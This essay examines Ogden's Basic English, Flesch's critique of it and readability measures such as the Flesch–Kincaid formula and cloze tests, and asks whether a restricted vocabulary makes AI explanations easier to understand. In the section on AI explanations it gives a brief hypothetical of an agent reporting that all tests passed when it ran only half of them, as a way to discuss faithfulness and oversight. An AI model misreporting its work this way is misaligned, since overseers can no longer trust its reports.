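# Basic English and AI explanations: does a small vocabulary make text easier to understand?

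## Basic English, and how ease of reading is measured

Basic English is a version of English with a vocabulary of 850 words. The English linguist and philosopher C. K. Ogden published it in 1930, both as an international second language and as a first step for people who planned to learn full English. In *Basic English* (1930), he called the words "scientifically selected". Rudolf Flesch, an American writer on readability, argued in a 1944 article for *Harper's Magazine* that the choice was arbitrary, and pointed out that no study had shown that the 850 words made English any simpler.

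The same doubt applies to the explanations that AI systems give of their answers and their work. A user can tell a system to keep to a short list of common words, but the explanation can still be long or vague, and a reader may find it easy without having understood it. Whether the word list helps depends on how it affects readers, and the different ways of measuring that effect do not always give the same result.

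### What Basic English was and what became of it

Ogden's list has 600 nouns (200 of them for things that a picture can show), 150 adjectives, and 100 grammatical words, including the verbs. The list is short largely because it has so few verbs. Johnson's *Basic English* reprints a talk in which I. A. Richards, the critic who wrote *The Meaning of Meaning* with Ogden, counted only sixteen, plus *may* and *will*. A user of Basic combines these verbs with prepositions to replace all the others, so that *enter* becomes *go into*. Five rules cover plurals, compounds, derived words, comparatives and adverbs. Scientists could add 100 general science words and 50 for their own field, for a total of 1,000. Ogden estimated that a foreigner needed two to four years of hard work to learn an ordinary English vocabulary, and he wanted to cut that to two months at most.

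He had foreign learners in mind. Winston Churchill, the wartime prime minister and Basic's best-known supporter, told the House of Commons that it was "not intended for use among English-speaking people" (Hansard, 1943). Richards likewise saw no good reason to use Basic with anyone who knew English fully. Many people who read AI explanations are fluent, so even a large benefit to learners would not show whether Basic helps fluent readers.

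Churchill praised Basic in a speech at Harvard in 1943 and appointed a committee of ministers to study it. In March 1944 he announced the outcome (Hansard, 1944). The government would promote Basic abroad as an auxiliary language through the British Council and its diplomats, and would invite some colonial governments to try farming and hygiene handbooks written in Basic. It would not favour Basic for teaching ordinary English, because other promising methods built up a vocabulary from counts of the words people use most. One member asked for a Basic translation of the announcement, so that the House could judge whether a foreigner using Basic could be both precise and easily understood. Churchill thought this was a good suggestion and said he would like to see how it worked out "before I commit myself".

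Little came of the plan. The government paid Ogden £23,000, but sources disagree about what the payment was for. The Spectator (1947) reported a minister's answer that it covered the copyright as well as Ogden's losses, while Lauwerys (1966), in *Basic English*, insisted that it was only compensation for damages. A Basic English Foundation started work in 1947 with about £100,000 of public money over six years, none of which it could spend abroad, and then the grants stopped. Lauwerys, who chaired the Foundation and so was hardly neutral, blamed official delay and incompetence and gave very little weight to criticisms of the system. Lockhart (1968), a former colleague of Ogden's, conceded that the hopes for Basic as a world language had "unfortunately not been realized". This history does not show whether the 850 words made English easier, because a scheme can fail for lack of money and printing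 paper whatever its merits.

Basic English influenced the Voice of America's broadcasts for learners and Simplified Technical English, which aerospace firms use for maintenance manuals. Basic's word list is an example of a *controlled vocabulary*, a fixed list of words that a writer or an AI model keeps to. A *controlled language* restricts the grammar as well as the words, as Simplified Technical English does with its rules on sentence length. Basic is strict about words but fairly relaxed about grammar. Here, *free simplification* means rewriting a text to make it easier without following a word list. Evidence that free simplification helps readers is not necessarily evidence that a word list does.

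### One sentence in two versions

The Atlantic Charter, the statement of war aims that Roosevelt and Churchill issued in 1941, exists in both standard English and Basic English. In the US Social Security Administration's *Text of the Atlantic Charter*, the first point reads: "First, their countries seek no aggrandizement, territorial or other". The version in the *Atlantic Charter in Basic English* (1944) is longer: "First, their countries will do nothing to make themselves stronger by taking more land ..."

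In *The System of Basic English* (1934), Ogden promised that Basic would not look or sound different from normal English, and in this example he was right, since nothing in the Basic version is odd or ungrammatical. Readers who do not know the word *aggrandizement* will understand this version better, but the rest have to read 22 words instead of nine. Sir Herbert Williams, a member of Parliament, complained about this difference in length on 30 March 1944 and maintained that nine words of Basic would have been enough. Churchill told him to take it up with the Basic experts (Hansard, 1944).

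Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used Basic English in 1948 as an example of highly redundant prose, in which a reader can predict much of each sentence from the rest. He connected this redundancy with the way passages get longer when translated into Basic. If he was right, the small vocabulary itself explains some of the extra words in the Charter, though Williams may still have been right that this translator used more than necessary.

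### Measuring the reader

*Comprehension* means what a reader can correctly answer or do after reading. Researchers commonly measure it with multiple-choice questions. Those who used such questions to grade texts often took 75 percent correct as the sign that a reader had understood a passage. The weakness of this method is that an examiner can make a hard text look easy by asking only about its easy parts.

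The *cloze test*, which Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953, avoids this. The examiner deletes words from a passage by a mechanical rule, such as every fifth word, and readers fill the gaps. Matuschak, in notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure", traces the name to "closure", the psychologists' term for the way people see a broken circle as whole, and stresses that nobody picks the deleted words by hand, as a teacher would in an ordinary fill-in-the-blank exercise. The score is the number of words that readers restore. It depends on the reader as well as the passage, and Taylor later used cloze scores to compare people in *"Cloze" Readability Scores as Indices of Individual Differences in Comprehension and Aptitude* (1957).

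Cloze scores look low compared with school marks. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, cite earlier research in which 35 to 40 percent on a cloze test corresponded to about 75 percent on multiple-choice questions. This is partly because cloze marking is strict. In their own study for the US Navy, readers had to supply the exact word, with only small misspellings allowed.

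Cloze tests pose a particular problem for Basic English, because a restricted text might beat the original partly because its predictable wording makes gaps easy to fill. Deleting every fifth word from the Basic version of the Charter's first point removes *do*, *stronger*, *or* and *any*. A fluent reader could restore three of these from grammar and habit, with hardly a thought for what the two countries were promising; only *stronger* requires understanding the sentence. A careful experimenter would therefore add questions about the content that readers of either version could answer.

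Reading time is easy to record but hard to interpret on its own. A reader may finish quickly because the text was clear or because they skimmed it, so reading time is only informative alongside a comprehension score. Someone might also read a Basic English sentence faster per word than the original but take longer overall because it has more words. For a person with forty reports to check, total time matters more than time per word.

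Another measure is *perceived ease*, which is how easy readers say a text was. It is useful because people tend to give up on texts they find hard. But it can be misleading, since readers who miss the point of a passage do not always realize it and may rate the passage as easy.

### Measuring the text

A *readability formula* needs no readers at all once somebody has worked it out. It is an equation that predicts how hard a text will be from things a clerk or a computer can count. The best known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a person must have reached in order to read the text:

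grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The numbers come from the Navy study. Kincaid and his co-workers gave 531 enlisted personnel, most of them recent high-school graduates, a standard reading test that assigned each one a school grade level. Each person then took cloze tests on nine of 18 passages from Navy training manuals, with every fifth word missing. A passage received the grade at which half of the readers scored 35 percent or better, and the passages ranged from grade 5.5 to grade 16.3. The researchers then related those grades to average sentence length and average word length using multiple regression, a statistical method for finding the weights that best predict one quantity from several others.

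The example below applies the formula to the two versions of the Charter's first point. Single sentences are too short for a reliable score (the Navy passages averaged 170 words), but they are enough to show the arithmetic.

| | Ordinary English | Basic English |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the sentence | 9 | 22 |
| Syllables | 18 | 32 |
| Syllables per word | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.39 × words per sentence | 3.51 | 8.58 |
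| 11.8 × syllables per word | 23.60 | 17.16 |
| Grade, after subtracting 15.59 | 11.5 | 10.2 |

Basic's shorter words lower the score by more than six grades, but its longer sentence raises it by five. The net drop is a little over one grade, much less than one might expect from replacing *aggrandizement* with words that a small child knows.

The grade can also improve without the text becoming easier to understand, or stay the same when the difficulty changes. A full stop after the eleventh word of the Basic version would lower its grade to 5.9, although the words after the stop would no longer form a sentence. Printing all 22 words in reverse order would leave the grade at 10.2. Replacing *aggrandizement* in the ordinary version with *information*, a more familiar word that also has four syllables, would not change that version's grade. The formula measures only the text, so showing that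 somebody understood it requires testing readers.

Flesch, whose formula grew out of his doctoral research at Columbia, granted in *How to Write Plain English* (1979) that a "mechanical gadget" seemed an unintelligent way to deal with writing, but replied that the formula worked because it reflected how the mind takes in a page. He was partly right. Long words tend to be rare and long sentences tend to demand more of memory, but only loosely. Kincaid and colleagues put the correlation between existing formulas and schoolchildren's comprehension scores at about 0.70, which means that the formulas accounted for roughly half of the variation. They expected a lower correlation for sailors reading technical manuals. They also suspected that repeated technical words pushed the computed grade above the real difficulty. The formula counts the three syllables of *compressor* each time the word appears,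 even after a trainee has learned it.

A Flesch–Kincaid grade is best read as a prediction of how hard a text will be to read, based on how well some Navy trainees understood some Navy manuals in 1974. It is useful for spotting texts that are likely to give readers trouble, but it is much weaker evidence when the writer or AI model has been trying to get a good grade.

### Explanations from AI systems

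An AI system's explanation can take several forms. A chatbot may write an answer and then its reasons. An agent, a system that carries out a task on its own over many steps, may finish with a summary of the files it changed, the tests it ran and anything it left undone. A system that makes predictions may attach a few concept labels to each one. For example, a program that grades knee X-rays might print "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space" beside the grade. A writer could restrict the chatbot's reasons or the agent's summary to Ogden's list, almost unchanged. Concept labels contain no prose to simplify, so a small vocabulary there means a small number of concepts.

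*Oversight* is people checking an AI system's output or conduct and deciding whether to accept it, which takes more than comprehension. If an agent reports "I ran all the tests and they passed" when it ran only half of them, the sentence is easy to understand but false. It lacks *faithfulness*, the accuracy with which an explanation describes what the system did. Neither a readability formula nor a cloze test would detect the problem. To catch the error, the reader needs other information, such as a log of the tests or a rough idea of how long they should have taken.

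Plain words might make readers more prone to *overreliance*, which is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. They might also help readers catch errors, because a definite claim such as "I ran all the tests" is easier to check than a vague one such as "validation concluded satisfactorily". Researchers can find out by giving people explanations of work that contains known mistakes and counting how many they catch.

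There are roughly four views on what to do. Ogden, and later the designers of controlled languages, would limit the vocabulary to words readers have already learned. A second view, which follows from Flesch's complaint, is to test readers before trusting any word list. Others think that understanding depends mostly on how the text is organised and what the reader already knows, and that short words do little for someone who lacks the background. The fourth view is that an explanation is good if its reader can check it against what the system actually did, whether its words are easy or hard.

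## Ogden's case for a fixed list of 850 words

Ogden's case began with the problem that people who speak the same language still misunderstand one another. In *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), he and Richards argued that a word is connected to the thing it stands for only through the thought it calls up in the hearer. Two people can therefore use one word for different things without noticing. They called the habit of forgetting this middle step "word-magic". Their remedy was a form of paraphrase, which McElvenny explains in detail in *The application of C.K. Ogden's semiotics in Basic English* (2015). The speaker starts from something both people can point to or have experienced, and reaches the intended meaning by steps the hearer can follow.

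In his 1939 talk, Richards recalled how this turned into a plan for a language. He and Ogden were comparing definitions of things "from a rabbit to a concept" and noticed that the same words kept coming up. If a small set of words could define all the others, people could in principle manage with the small set alone. At first, they thought using such a language would take more intelligence than anyone could count on, and they could not see how to make it sound like ordinary English.

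A writer who paraphrases without a fixed list can replace one vague word with another. Ogden (1937), in *Basic English and Grammatical Reform*, suggested that schools use translation into Basic instead of the usual paraphrasing exercises. Basic leaves out most synonyms, so a pupil has to work out what a sentence means before he can reword it. He also has to separate facts from opinions. *A General View of the System of Basic English*, which a committee of Basic's supporters wrote for American teachers, gives the example of *avarice* and *thriftiness*. Both mean caring about money, and they differ mostly in whether the speaker approves. A pupil who has neither word must say what someone does with money, and can then add what he thinks of it.

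Richards and Gibson (1945) give a strong example of the argument in *Learning Basic English*. In 1943 President Roosevelt read reporters a letter that an official had drafted for him about blacking out federal buildings during air raids. The letter said that offices could go dark "by termination of the illumination". Roosevelt told his press secretary to have it rewritten to tell people to turn out the lights. Richards and Gibson's version in Basic, "put the lights out", makes it clear what to do.

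An AI agent following the same rule could not report that "validation concluded satisfactorily", because none of those words is on Ogden's list. It could still write "the tests went well", which is valid Basic but no clearer about which tests it ran.

A writer forced to be definite may settle on the wrong meaning. Ogden put the Gettysburg Address into Basic to show that prose with few verbs need not be awkward. He had to replace 55 different words, and the opening sentence grew from 30 words to 46. Lincoln's phrase "conceived in Liberty" became "came to birth in the thought that all men are free". The new wording is clearer and more specific, but Lincoln did not say it. Such a change is a matter of taste in a speech, but it would be an error in an account of what a machine did.

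### How words got onto the list

In *The Basic Dictionary*, Ogden (1932) describes starting from about 7,500 words that everyone knows and dealing with the verbs first. He thought a typical verb combined several ideas, as *disembark* combines an action (*get*), a direction (*off*) and a thing (*a ship*). He kept sixteen verbs, which he called "operators" and which mostly name simple bodily acts such as *put* and *take*. With prepositions to supply the direction, they gave him substitutes for some 2,000 common verbs. In one of his sample stories, *come*, *go* and *get* replace 21 verbs, including *pursue*, *climb* and *permeate*. The replacements do not always match. In one version a dog hears a fly, while in the other it only goes "with the fly".

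Ogden removed about 1,500 more words by dropping abstract and emotional ones. For the rest he used a method he called "panoptic conjugation". He wrote a word in the middle of a circle and drew lines out from it like spokes. Each line stood for one way another word's meaning could be related to the first, such as a difference in age or sex. At the outer end of each line he wrote the word, if English had one, that differed from the middle word in that way. His 1930 diagram had twenty of these "routes of definition", along with metaphor, opposition and derivation.

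Ogden's own example was *dog*. The line for time led to *puppy*, which he could drop because Basic already had *young* and a learner could say *a young dog*. *Female* also made *bitch* unnecessary. Some lines stayed empty. For example, English has *plaintiff* and *client* for people involved in the law but no special word for a dog in that position. Under Ogden's general rule, which he called the elimination formula, a word at the edge could go if someone could get to its meaning from the middle word in nine words or fewer. *A young dog* takes three words, and "a man much smaller than normal size", which replaced *dwarf*, takes seven.

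A word that could be paraphrased could still stay if the paraphrase was awkward, the word was very frequent, it helped to avoid two words with the same sound, or it was useful for making other words and metaphors. By 1928 Ogden had a provisional list and about 250 words still in doubt. He and his helpers settled these by translating all kinds of material into Basic and seeing where they got stuck.

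### Why Ogden did not count words

Several of Ogden's rivals built their lists from counts of the words people use most. Ogden wanted to find how few words people needed, and he thought word counts were the wrong way to do it because common words often duplicate one another. He left out *chair*, one of the most common nouns in English, because *seat* covers chairs, thrones and settees and also gives *seated*. Richards and Gibson similarly argued that *the* and *of* are frequent because they are necessary, but that a word can be frequent without being necessary.

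Ogden also had technical objections to word-frequency counts. They usually treated each spelling as one word, whatever it meant in the sentence. He also saw little sense in ranking words beyond the 1,500 most common when the counts covered fewer than 50 million words of text. These were reasonable complaints about the counts of the 1930s. Even so, by Richards and Gibson's figures, 500 of Basic's 850 words were among the most frequent in English.

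How often a word appears in print is a rough guide to whether readers will know it, and Ogden's method did not take this into account. *Seat* may cover more things than *chair*, but using it to shorten the word list does not help a reader who is looking at a chair.

Ogden was equally scornful of early attempts to predict reading difficulty. In his 1937 pamphlet he printed a long equation from *What Makes a Book Readable*, a University of Chicago Press book, and made fun of its decimal places. The equation predicted how well adults of limited reading ability would understand a passage from features such as hard words and sentence length. It was far from precise, with a correlation of about 0.64, but it was based on tests of readers. Repeating words raised the predicted score, which favours a small vocabulary like Basic's, but prepositional phrases lowered it, and Ogden's way of replacing verbs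 produces many of them.

### Rules and judgement

Ogden's method was less exact than it sounds. McElvenny points out that Ogden never properly defined the routes of definition, so readers have to infer them from the examples. His diagram had twenty routes, but elsewhere he wrote of thirty. He also did not explain why the limit was nine words, or how to tell whether a paraphrase was awkward. He wanted to avoid words that sound alike, yet *I* and *eye* are both on the list. He could keep a word because it was used often, although he thought little of frequency counts.

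Individual decisions show how much Ogden relied on taste. He could describe a smile in terms of face muscles, but he kept *smile* as a concession to everyday conversation. He replaced *widow* with "woman not married again", which he admitted was adequate only for a passport. The phrase is also a bad definition because it can describe a divorced woman too.

Ogden's replacement for *barbaric* was worse. He suggested "like the natives of Central Africa or the South Sea Islands", which at eleven words exceeds his own limit. His method was supposed to separate facts from attitudes, but here it turned a general insult into an insult to particular peoples. Simple words do not prevent this, and readers may even be less likely to question a prejudice that looks like a plain description.

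Ogden had practical reasons for settling on 850 words. He wanted a list that would fit legibly on the back of a sheet of notepaper, that people could learn in thirty to fifty hours, and that would be complete enough to use as a first stage. He therefore worked towards a target size rather than letting his analysis alone determine the length, and he attributed his success partly to good luck and partly to "dexterous manipulation".

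Ogden's choice of words was not entirely arbitrary. He had a theory, and he and his colleagues spent years comparing words. In *Why the linguist needs the historian* (Language on the Move, 2020), McElvenny defended the method against the impression that it was little more than an improvised rule of thumb. But "scientifically selected" is too strong. A second team with the same instructions would have had to make hundreds of its own judgements about awkwardness and usefulness, and could easily have ended up with a different list. McElvenny's earlier paper compares the procedure to an art, which seems about right.

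The translation tests showed that a skilled writer could express a wide range of material in Basic. Their more serious limitation is that Ogden gave no scores from anyone who had read the translations, although his Orthological Institute in Cambridge had translated hundreds of thousands of words by the time he wrote his introduction to the dictionary. Flesch's other complaint, that no study had shown the words to be simpler, therefore stands whether or not the selection method was sound.

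### Whether there were really 850 words

Morris Swadesh, a linguist serving in the US Army, wrote in *Scientific Linguistics and Basic English* (1944) that the figure of 850 words was "not true". He took his evidence from Ogden's own rules, which also allowed numbers, units of measurement, mathematical terms, lists for each science, the names of plants, animals and local foods, and any other word that was inconvenient to paraphrase. None of these counted towards the 850. Ogden added the science words to deal with technical writing, but people still had to learn them.

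Ogden also left "international" words out of the count because he supposed that people everywhere already knew them. Swadesh doubted that any such words existed. Beer is *cerveza* in Spanish and *peevo* in Russian, and the Chinese have their own names for pianos and restaurants. Ogden did not count compounds either. A learner who knows *sun* and *light* can work out *sunlight*, but knowing *some* and *what* does not help with *somewhat*. Some of Basic's own inventions, such as "drops of heat" for sweat, would puzzle even a native speaker.

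Swadesh guessed that the real total was many thousands. He more or less admitted that nobody knew the number, and he called for a proper count.

Even the official words were harder to learn than one would expect from a list of 850, because most have several meanings. *Letter*, for example, can mean a character or something that comes in the post. Ogden's guide to the senses of his words ran to 101 pages. Michael West, who wrote English readers for schools in India, argued in *Vocabulary Limitations* (1939) that *get up*, *get over an illness* and *get your hair cut* are as different for a learner as *invent*, *event* and *convention*. Printing *get* as a separate word makes the three phrases look like one item. He described a vocabulary as having two dimensions, the number of words and the number of meanings for each, and warned that cutting the first too far would increase the second.

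West compared some of these savings to a woman in a small flat buying a grand piano for a penny. A list that includes *broad* needs no new word for *broad daylight*, but the learner still has to learn the phrase, and the meaning of *broad* in it is so remote that they might as well memorise "zonk daylight". He wanted to count every separate use, form and fixed phrase, and thought a good small vocabulary would have perhaps 1,300 to 1,500 headwords.

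Ogden used this argument himself against ordinary English. He estimated that its 7,500 everyday words had another 10,000 meanings and needed at least 10,000 idioms, so the real burden on memory was about four times what a dictionary suggested. The same multiplier would turn Basic's 850 words into 3,400 items to learn. That is probably too high, since Ogden deliberately limited the senses a learner needed. Still, it is hardly fair to count the extra meanings of ordinary English words but not those of Basic words.

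Richards replied, reasonably, that anyone who learns English needs *put* and *together* sooner or later, so teaching *combine* does not avoid them. Verbs such as *continue* have complications too, since a person can continue his talk but cannot "go on his talk". With only sixteen verbs, a teacher has time to explain each one and introduce its extended meanings gradually. But this defends Basic only as a course of lessons. A foreign reader who comes across *get over* in a manual has no teacher to explain it, and a fluent reader does not need the lessons.

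In *Little English*, Janet Rankin Aiken (1936) complained that Basic lacked words such as *want*, *can* and *must*. Without them, "Maybe you want what you can get" became a fifteen-word sentence ending "you have a desire for what you are able to get". She also thought two or three hundred of the listed words were unnecessary, such as *sex*, since the list already had *male* and *female*.

Aiken, who taught English at Columbia University, also objected to the grammar. *Rain* was officially a noun in Basic, so a learner could say the more complicated "it had been raining" but not the simple "it rained". More broadly, she argued that all the word lists of the time dealt with the easy part of English, and that learners had more trouble with how words fit together. Both Aiken and West had worked on competing vocabularies, which is a reason for some caution about their verdicts, but anyone can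 check their examples.

In a 2020 reply to McElvenny on Language on the Move, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who has helped develop a different reduced English, passed on her colleague Cliff Goddard's remark that Basic is not especially simple. In a passage from the Basic Bible, he had found *grace*, *purpose*, *fear* and *approval*, abstract nouns that he thought English-speaking children did not use. Ogden's supporters acknowledged that words like *belief* and *hope* stood for nothing anyone could point to, but sensibly kept them because they were useful. A text can therefore stay within the 850 words and still be far from the everyday experience that was supposed to make Basic clear.

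Swadesh criticized Basic but had no doubt that it helped beginners. He wrote that learning to read books in it was "many times easier" than reading the average book in regular English, and that it had been a very successful first step in teaching English. He said nobody would have argued if its promoters had claimed only this, though he suspected that other beginners' vocabularies were better.

### What the teaching results show

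Learning a language quickly is different from understanding a particular text. A student who knows Basic's 850 words and no other English will understand a manual written in Basic better than the same manual in ordinary English, which is full of words she has never seen. The same would be true if she had studied a different list and the manual used only words from that list. A fluent reader, who knows the words in both manuals, does not get this advantage.

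Nearly all the promoters' evidence was about learning. Richards told The Harvard Crimson that mastering Basic took a tenth of the work of learning English (*Richards Foresees Basic English as International*, 1944). In his 1939 talk he said that his group in China could give pupils a better introduction to English in two years than schools had previously managed in six, but he gave no test scores. His group had also changed the teaching method, giving children a written text from the start instead of months of speech they could not follow. Even if the improvement was as large as he believed, the word list may not have been the main cause. More than two thousand children in Copenhagen were trying out Basic at the time, but Richards had no results from them yet.

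His most famous success was with about 1,000 Chinese naval trainees in Miami. According to Time's *Education: Globalingo*, only about 100 spoke English when they arrived, and about 300 of the others could not write Chinese. Within 18 weeks they had passed examinations in gunnery and other naval subjects. The Harvard Crimson's *Faculty Profile* (1946) reports that they learned enough Basic in six weeks to operate a ship, though the six weeks may cover only the language part of the course.

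The teaching was impressive, but neither article mentions a comparison group. The trainees had films made for the purpose and a pressing reason to learn. They may not have needed most of Ogden's list, since Richards said 400 words were enough to run a battleship. Swadesh noted that the US Army had developed quick courses in French, Turkish, Chinese and several other languages, also with small beginners' vocabularies. So the trainees might have done as well with intensive practice and a different short list of useful words.

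Richards did report one comparison between readers, an experiment at the Great Lakes naval training station. He described it in a wartime Harvard Crimson article, *Richards Says Basic, English Will Aid Education, Press*. A group of 15 to 20 sailors studied a Basic version of *The Bluejackets' Manual*, the US Navy's handbook for recruits. They learned faster and scored better than sailors who used the standard text.

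The Navy result is much closer to the right kind of evidence, and it went against Richards's earlier view that Basic had no use among people who knew English well. But the newspaper did not report the scores, how many sailors read the standard manual, how the Navy chose the two groups or what was in the test. With so few people, a handful of good readers in the Basic group could explain the result. Whoever rewrote the manual may also have cut material, shortened sentences or put the instructions in a better order. If so, the sailors might have done just as well with a version that was equally well edited but had no limit on vocabulary.

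## Flesch's case for testing readers

Rudolf Flesch published "How Basic Is Basic English?" in *Harper's Magazine* in March 1944, the same month Churchill announced that the government would promote Basic abroad. Flesch was an Austrian lawyer who had fled the Nazis in 1938. His degree did not count in the United States, so he took other jobs. According to DuBay's *The Principles of Readability* (2004), a refugee scholarship then took him to Columbia University, where he became an assistant in its Readability Laboratory. By 1944 he had a doctorate and his own formula for predicting how hard a text would be. Unlike West and Aiken, he had no rival word list to offer, but because of his formula he was not a disinterested critic either.

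### What the article claimed

Flesch called Basic "neither basic nor English". *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) quotes several passages from his article, which opens with Churchill. Flesch wrote that, in Churchill's place, he would not like to have to call Hitler "a very bad man" or a bomber a plane that drops "hollow balls full of substance with a tendency to go off".

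The joke's serious point is that a paraphrase in easy words can be harder to understand than the word it replaces. Anyone who read a newspaper in 1944 knew what a bomber was, but would have had to work out what the paraphrase meant. The point holds only for readers who already know the original word.

The example is also a little unfair to Ogden. Flesch's full paraphrase has twenty words, far over Ogden's limit of nine, so by Ogden's rules *bomber* should have stayed in Basic. The official Basic version of the Atlantic Charter is wordy, but its first point contains nothing this clumsy. Flesch relied on his readers finding the paraphrase absurd, when he could have shown it to a few dozen people and asked them what it described.

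Flesch also called Ogden's choice of words arbitrary. In his view, Ogden had deliberately avoided "the scientific approach" and had not been "lucky enough to find the key to simplicity by accident". Ogden had refused to count how often people use each word, but Flesch did not believe in word counts either. Muller (1947) noted in *Formula for Writing*, a review of Flesch's 1946 book, that Flesch rejected both Ogden's system and *The Teacher's Word Book*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike's list of 10,000 English words in order of frequency. Earlier researchers had used Thorndike's list to judge how hard a book was, but Flesch argued that a passage full of rare words could still be easy to read.

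Ogden and Flesch agreed that word frequency was a poor guide, but Ogden relied instead on analysing meanings and Flesch on testing readers. Ogden's method was not quite arbitrary, though it had no step in which a reader's difficulty could change the list. He settled the last 250 doubtful words by the difficulties of the people translating into Basic, who were all experts in it.

### Tests of simple wording before 1944

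Flesch also complained that no study had shown Basic to be simpler. West had already written in 1939 that the matter was "one for scientific examination" and not for journalism. In a paper given to a meeting of linguists in January 1944 and published as *Scientific Linguistics and Basic English*, Swadesh said that much work remained before anyone could give a full scientific report on Basic. He wanted researchers to measure how hard Basic was for foreign learners.

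By then American researchers had been comparing texts with readers' test scores for more than fifteen years. In 1928 Mabel Vogel and Carleton Washburne collected the titles of 700 books that nearly 37,000 children had read and liked. They compared the average score of each book's readers on a standard reading test with features of the book's language. Books whose readers scored higher tended to have more different words, more prepositions and more words missing from Thorndike's list.

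DuBay describes the studies of adults that followed in the 1930s. Ralph Ojemann took 16 magazine passages for parents, each about 500 words long, and asked adults multiple-choice questions about them. He gave each passage the grade level of the adults who could answer at least half. Edgar Dale and Ralph Tyler did something similar, testing adults who read poorly on 74 passages about personal health. William Gray and Bernice Leary, whose equation Ogden had mocked, tested about 800 adults on 48 short selections from popular books, magazines and newspapers. They counted 64 features of style. Sentence length and the percentage of easy words had the highest correlation with difficulty, 0.52, so each by itself accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

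These studies gave some support for using a small vocabulary, because passages with fewer hard words tended to be easier. But they compared passages on different subjects. A magazine article on washing your hands has fewer technical words than one on the thyroid gland, and it would probably be easier to follow even if both writers used the same vocabulary. To find out whether the words themselves matter, a researcher has to write the same content in two ways, give each version to a similar group of readers, and ask both groups the same questions.

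Researchers at the University of Iowa studied this problem well before Flesch's article. Charlette Foster wrote a master's thesis in 1931 on how paraphrasing historical material into words that children spoke and wrote affected comprehension. Huberteen Kueneman wrote another on vocabulary and comprehension in a single school subject. Karl Nolte studied the question in his doctoral research and published "Simplification of Vocabulary and Comprehension in Reading" in 1937. None of the three titles mentions Basic English, and a study of easier words tests Ogden's list only if one of the versions kept to it. Also in 1937, Ernest Horn, an expert on teaching social studies, warned against using word lists mechanically to rewrite schoolbooks.

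Jeanne Chall in 1958 and George Klare in 1963 each published a survey of readability research. Neither researcher was hostile to readability formulas. *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) reports that both noted that simplifying words and sentences did not consistently help readers answer more questions, recall more of the important content or remember it for longer.

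If none of the Iowa researchers used Basic, Flesch was essentially right. The nearest thing to evidence was Richards's trial with a few sailors at Great Lakes, which he reported without scores. Flesch could have made a broader complaint, because researchers had already studied whether easier words improve comprehension, and the surveys suggest that they did not reliably do so. That is a problem for Ogden and equally for anyone else who promises to make prose easier by changing its words, as Flesch later did.

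### Flesch's formula

Flesch set out his alternative in *Marks of readable style* (1943), his 69-page dissertation, and rewrote it for the general public in *The art of plain talk* (1946). It had no word list. A writer could use any word in the dictionary, and the formula predicted the difficulty of the result from three things:

- the average number of words in a sentence;
- how often the writer used affixes, which are prefixes and suffixes such as *un-* and *-ness*;
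- how often the writer referred to people, by name or with words such as *she*.

Longer sentences and more affixes raised the predicted difficulty, and references to people lowered it. According to Muller, Flesch chose these measures because earlier studies had found short sentences easier to understand, people like reading about people, and affixes suggest abstractness. English often makes an abstract word by adding affixes to a plainer one, as when *kind* becomes *unkindness*. Gray and Leary had already used sentence length and personal references, but counting affixes seems to have been Flesch's own idea.

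His notion of simplicity was therefore quite different from Ogden's. An early chapter of *The Art of Plain Talk* is titled "Let's start with Chinese", and Flesch called Chinese "the most grown-up talk of mankind" because its speakers had spent thousands of years simplifying it. He put English second because it had lost most of its word endings and relied on word order instead. Neither language has a small vocabulary. He admired how they put words together, which Aiken had accused the makers of word lists of ignoring in English.

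Basic would have had a mixed result on Flesch's formula. It would probably have done well on affixes, because Ogden removed most verbs and allowed only a few endings. It would often have done badly on sentence length, as the Charter's first point shows. Keeping to Basic's 850 words did not in itself improve a text's score, so a text that did so could score the same as one that used other words.

Flesch needed passages of known difficulty to work out how much weight to give each count. He used the McCall–Crabbs *Standard Test Lessons in Reading*, a set of short passages with questions for schoolchildren, as his colleague Irving Lorge had done a few years earlier. A passage was harder if pupils needed a higher reading level to answer its questions, and regression could find the combination of counts that best matched those levels. Pupils' answers therefore shaped the weights, whereas readers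 never had such influence over Ogden's list. If the pupils had found long sentences easier, the weight for sentence length would have had the opposite sign.

Flesch's data were convenient but not very suitable. He wanted to help adults and subtitled his dissertation "a study in adult education", but the passages and scores came from schools. DuBay, who defends readability formulas, concedes that the McCall–Crabbs passages were "far from ideal", although researchers kept using them as their standard until 1969.

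Counting affixes is also an unreliable way to tell how hard a word is. Anderson and Davison cite an estimate that printed school English contains about 240,000 different words, of which about 139,000 are compounds or derived words that a reader can work out from their parts. *Unladylike* and *rustproof* each appeared only twice in a sample of five million words, but few people who know *lady* and *rust* would be puzzled by them. *Tort* and *buffoon* have no affixes and are much harder. Flesch could reply that affixes only had to be more common in difficult passages, not to cause the difficulty. This reply is reasonable for grading a book, but it does not help a writer decide whether to take out *rustproof*.

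In 1948 Flesch replaced affixes with syllables and moved the references to people into a separate score for human interest. The main part became the Reading Ease formula, on which a higher score means an easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The Navy later adapted Flesch's 1948 formula to give a grade level. According to DuBay, it correlated 0.70 with the 1925 edition of the McCall–Crabbs tests and 0.64 with the 1950 edition.

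### Predicting difficulty and reducing it

A formula of this kind shows that passages with long words and long sentences are usually harder, but not that shortening the words and sentences will make a passage easier. Writers tend to use longer words for unfamiliar or complicated subjects, and the subject itself may cause the difficulty. A doctor who shortens every word in an account of kidney failure still has to explain how kidneys work.

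One of Flesch's own examples in *How to Write Plain English* shows how easily the two get mixed up. A bare statement that John loves Mary scored 92, or "very easy". Flesch then tried "John has a profound affection for Mary", which he described as saying the same thing with more sophistication. It has seven words and eleven syllables:

206.835 − 1.015 × 7 − 84.6 × (11 ÷ 7) = 66.8

He rounded this to 67, which counts as plain English. A third version scored 32. It adds that John does not normally show his deeper emotions, and it compares his feelings for Mary with his feelings for Lucy, Fran and Sue.

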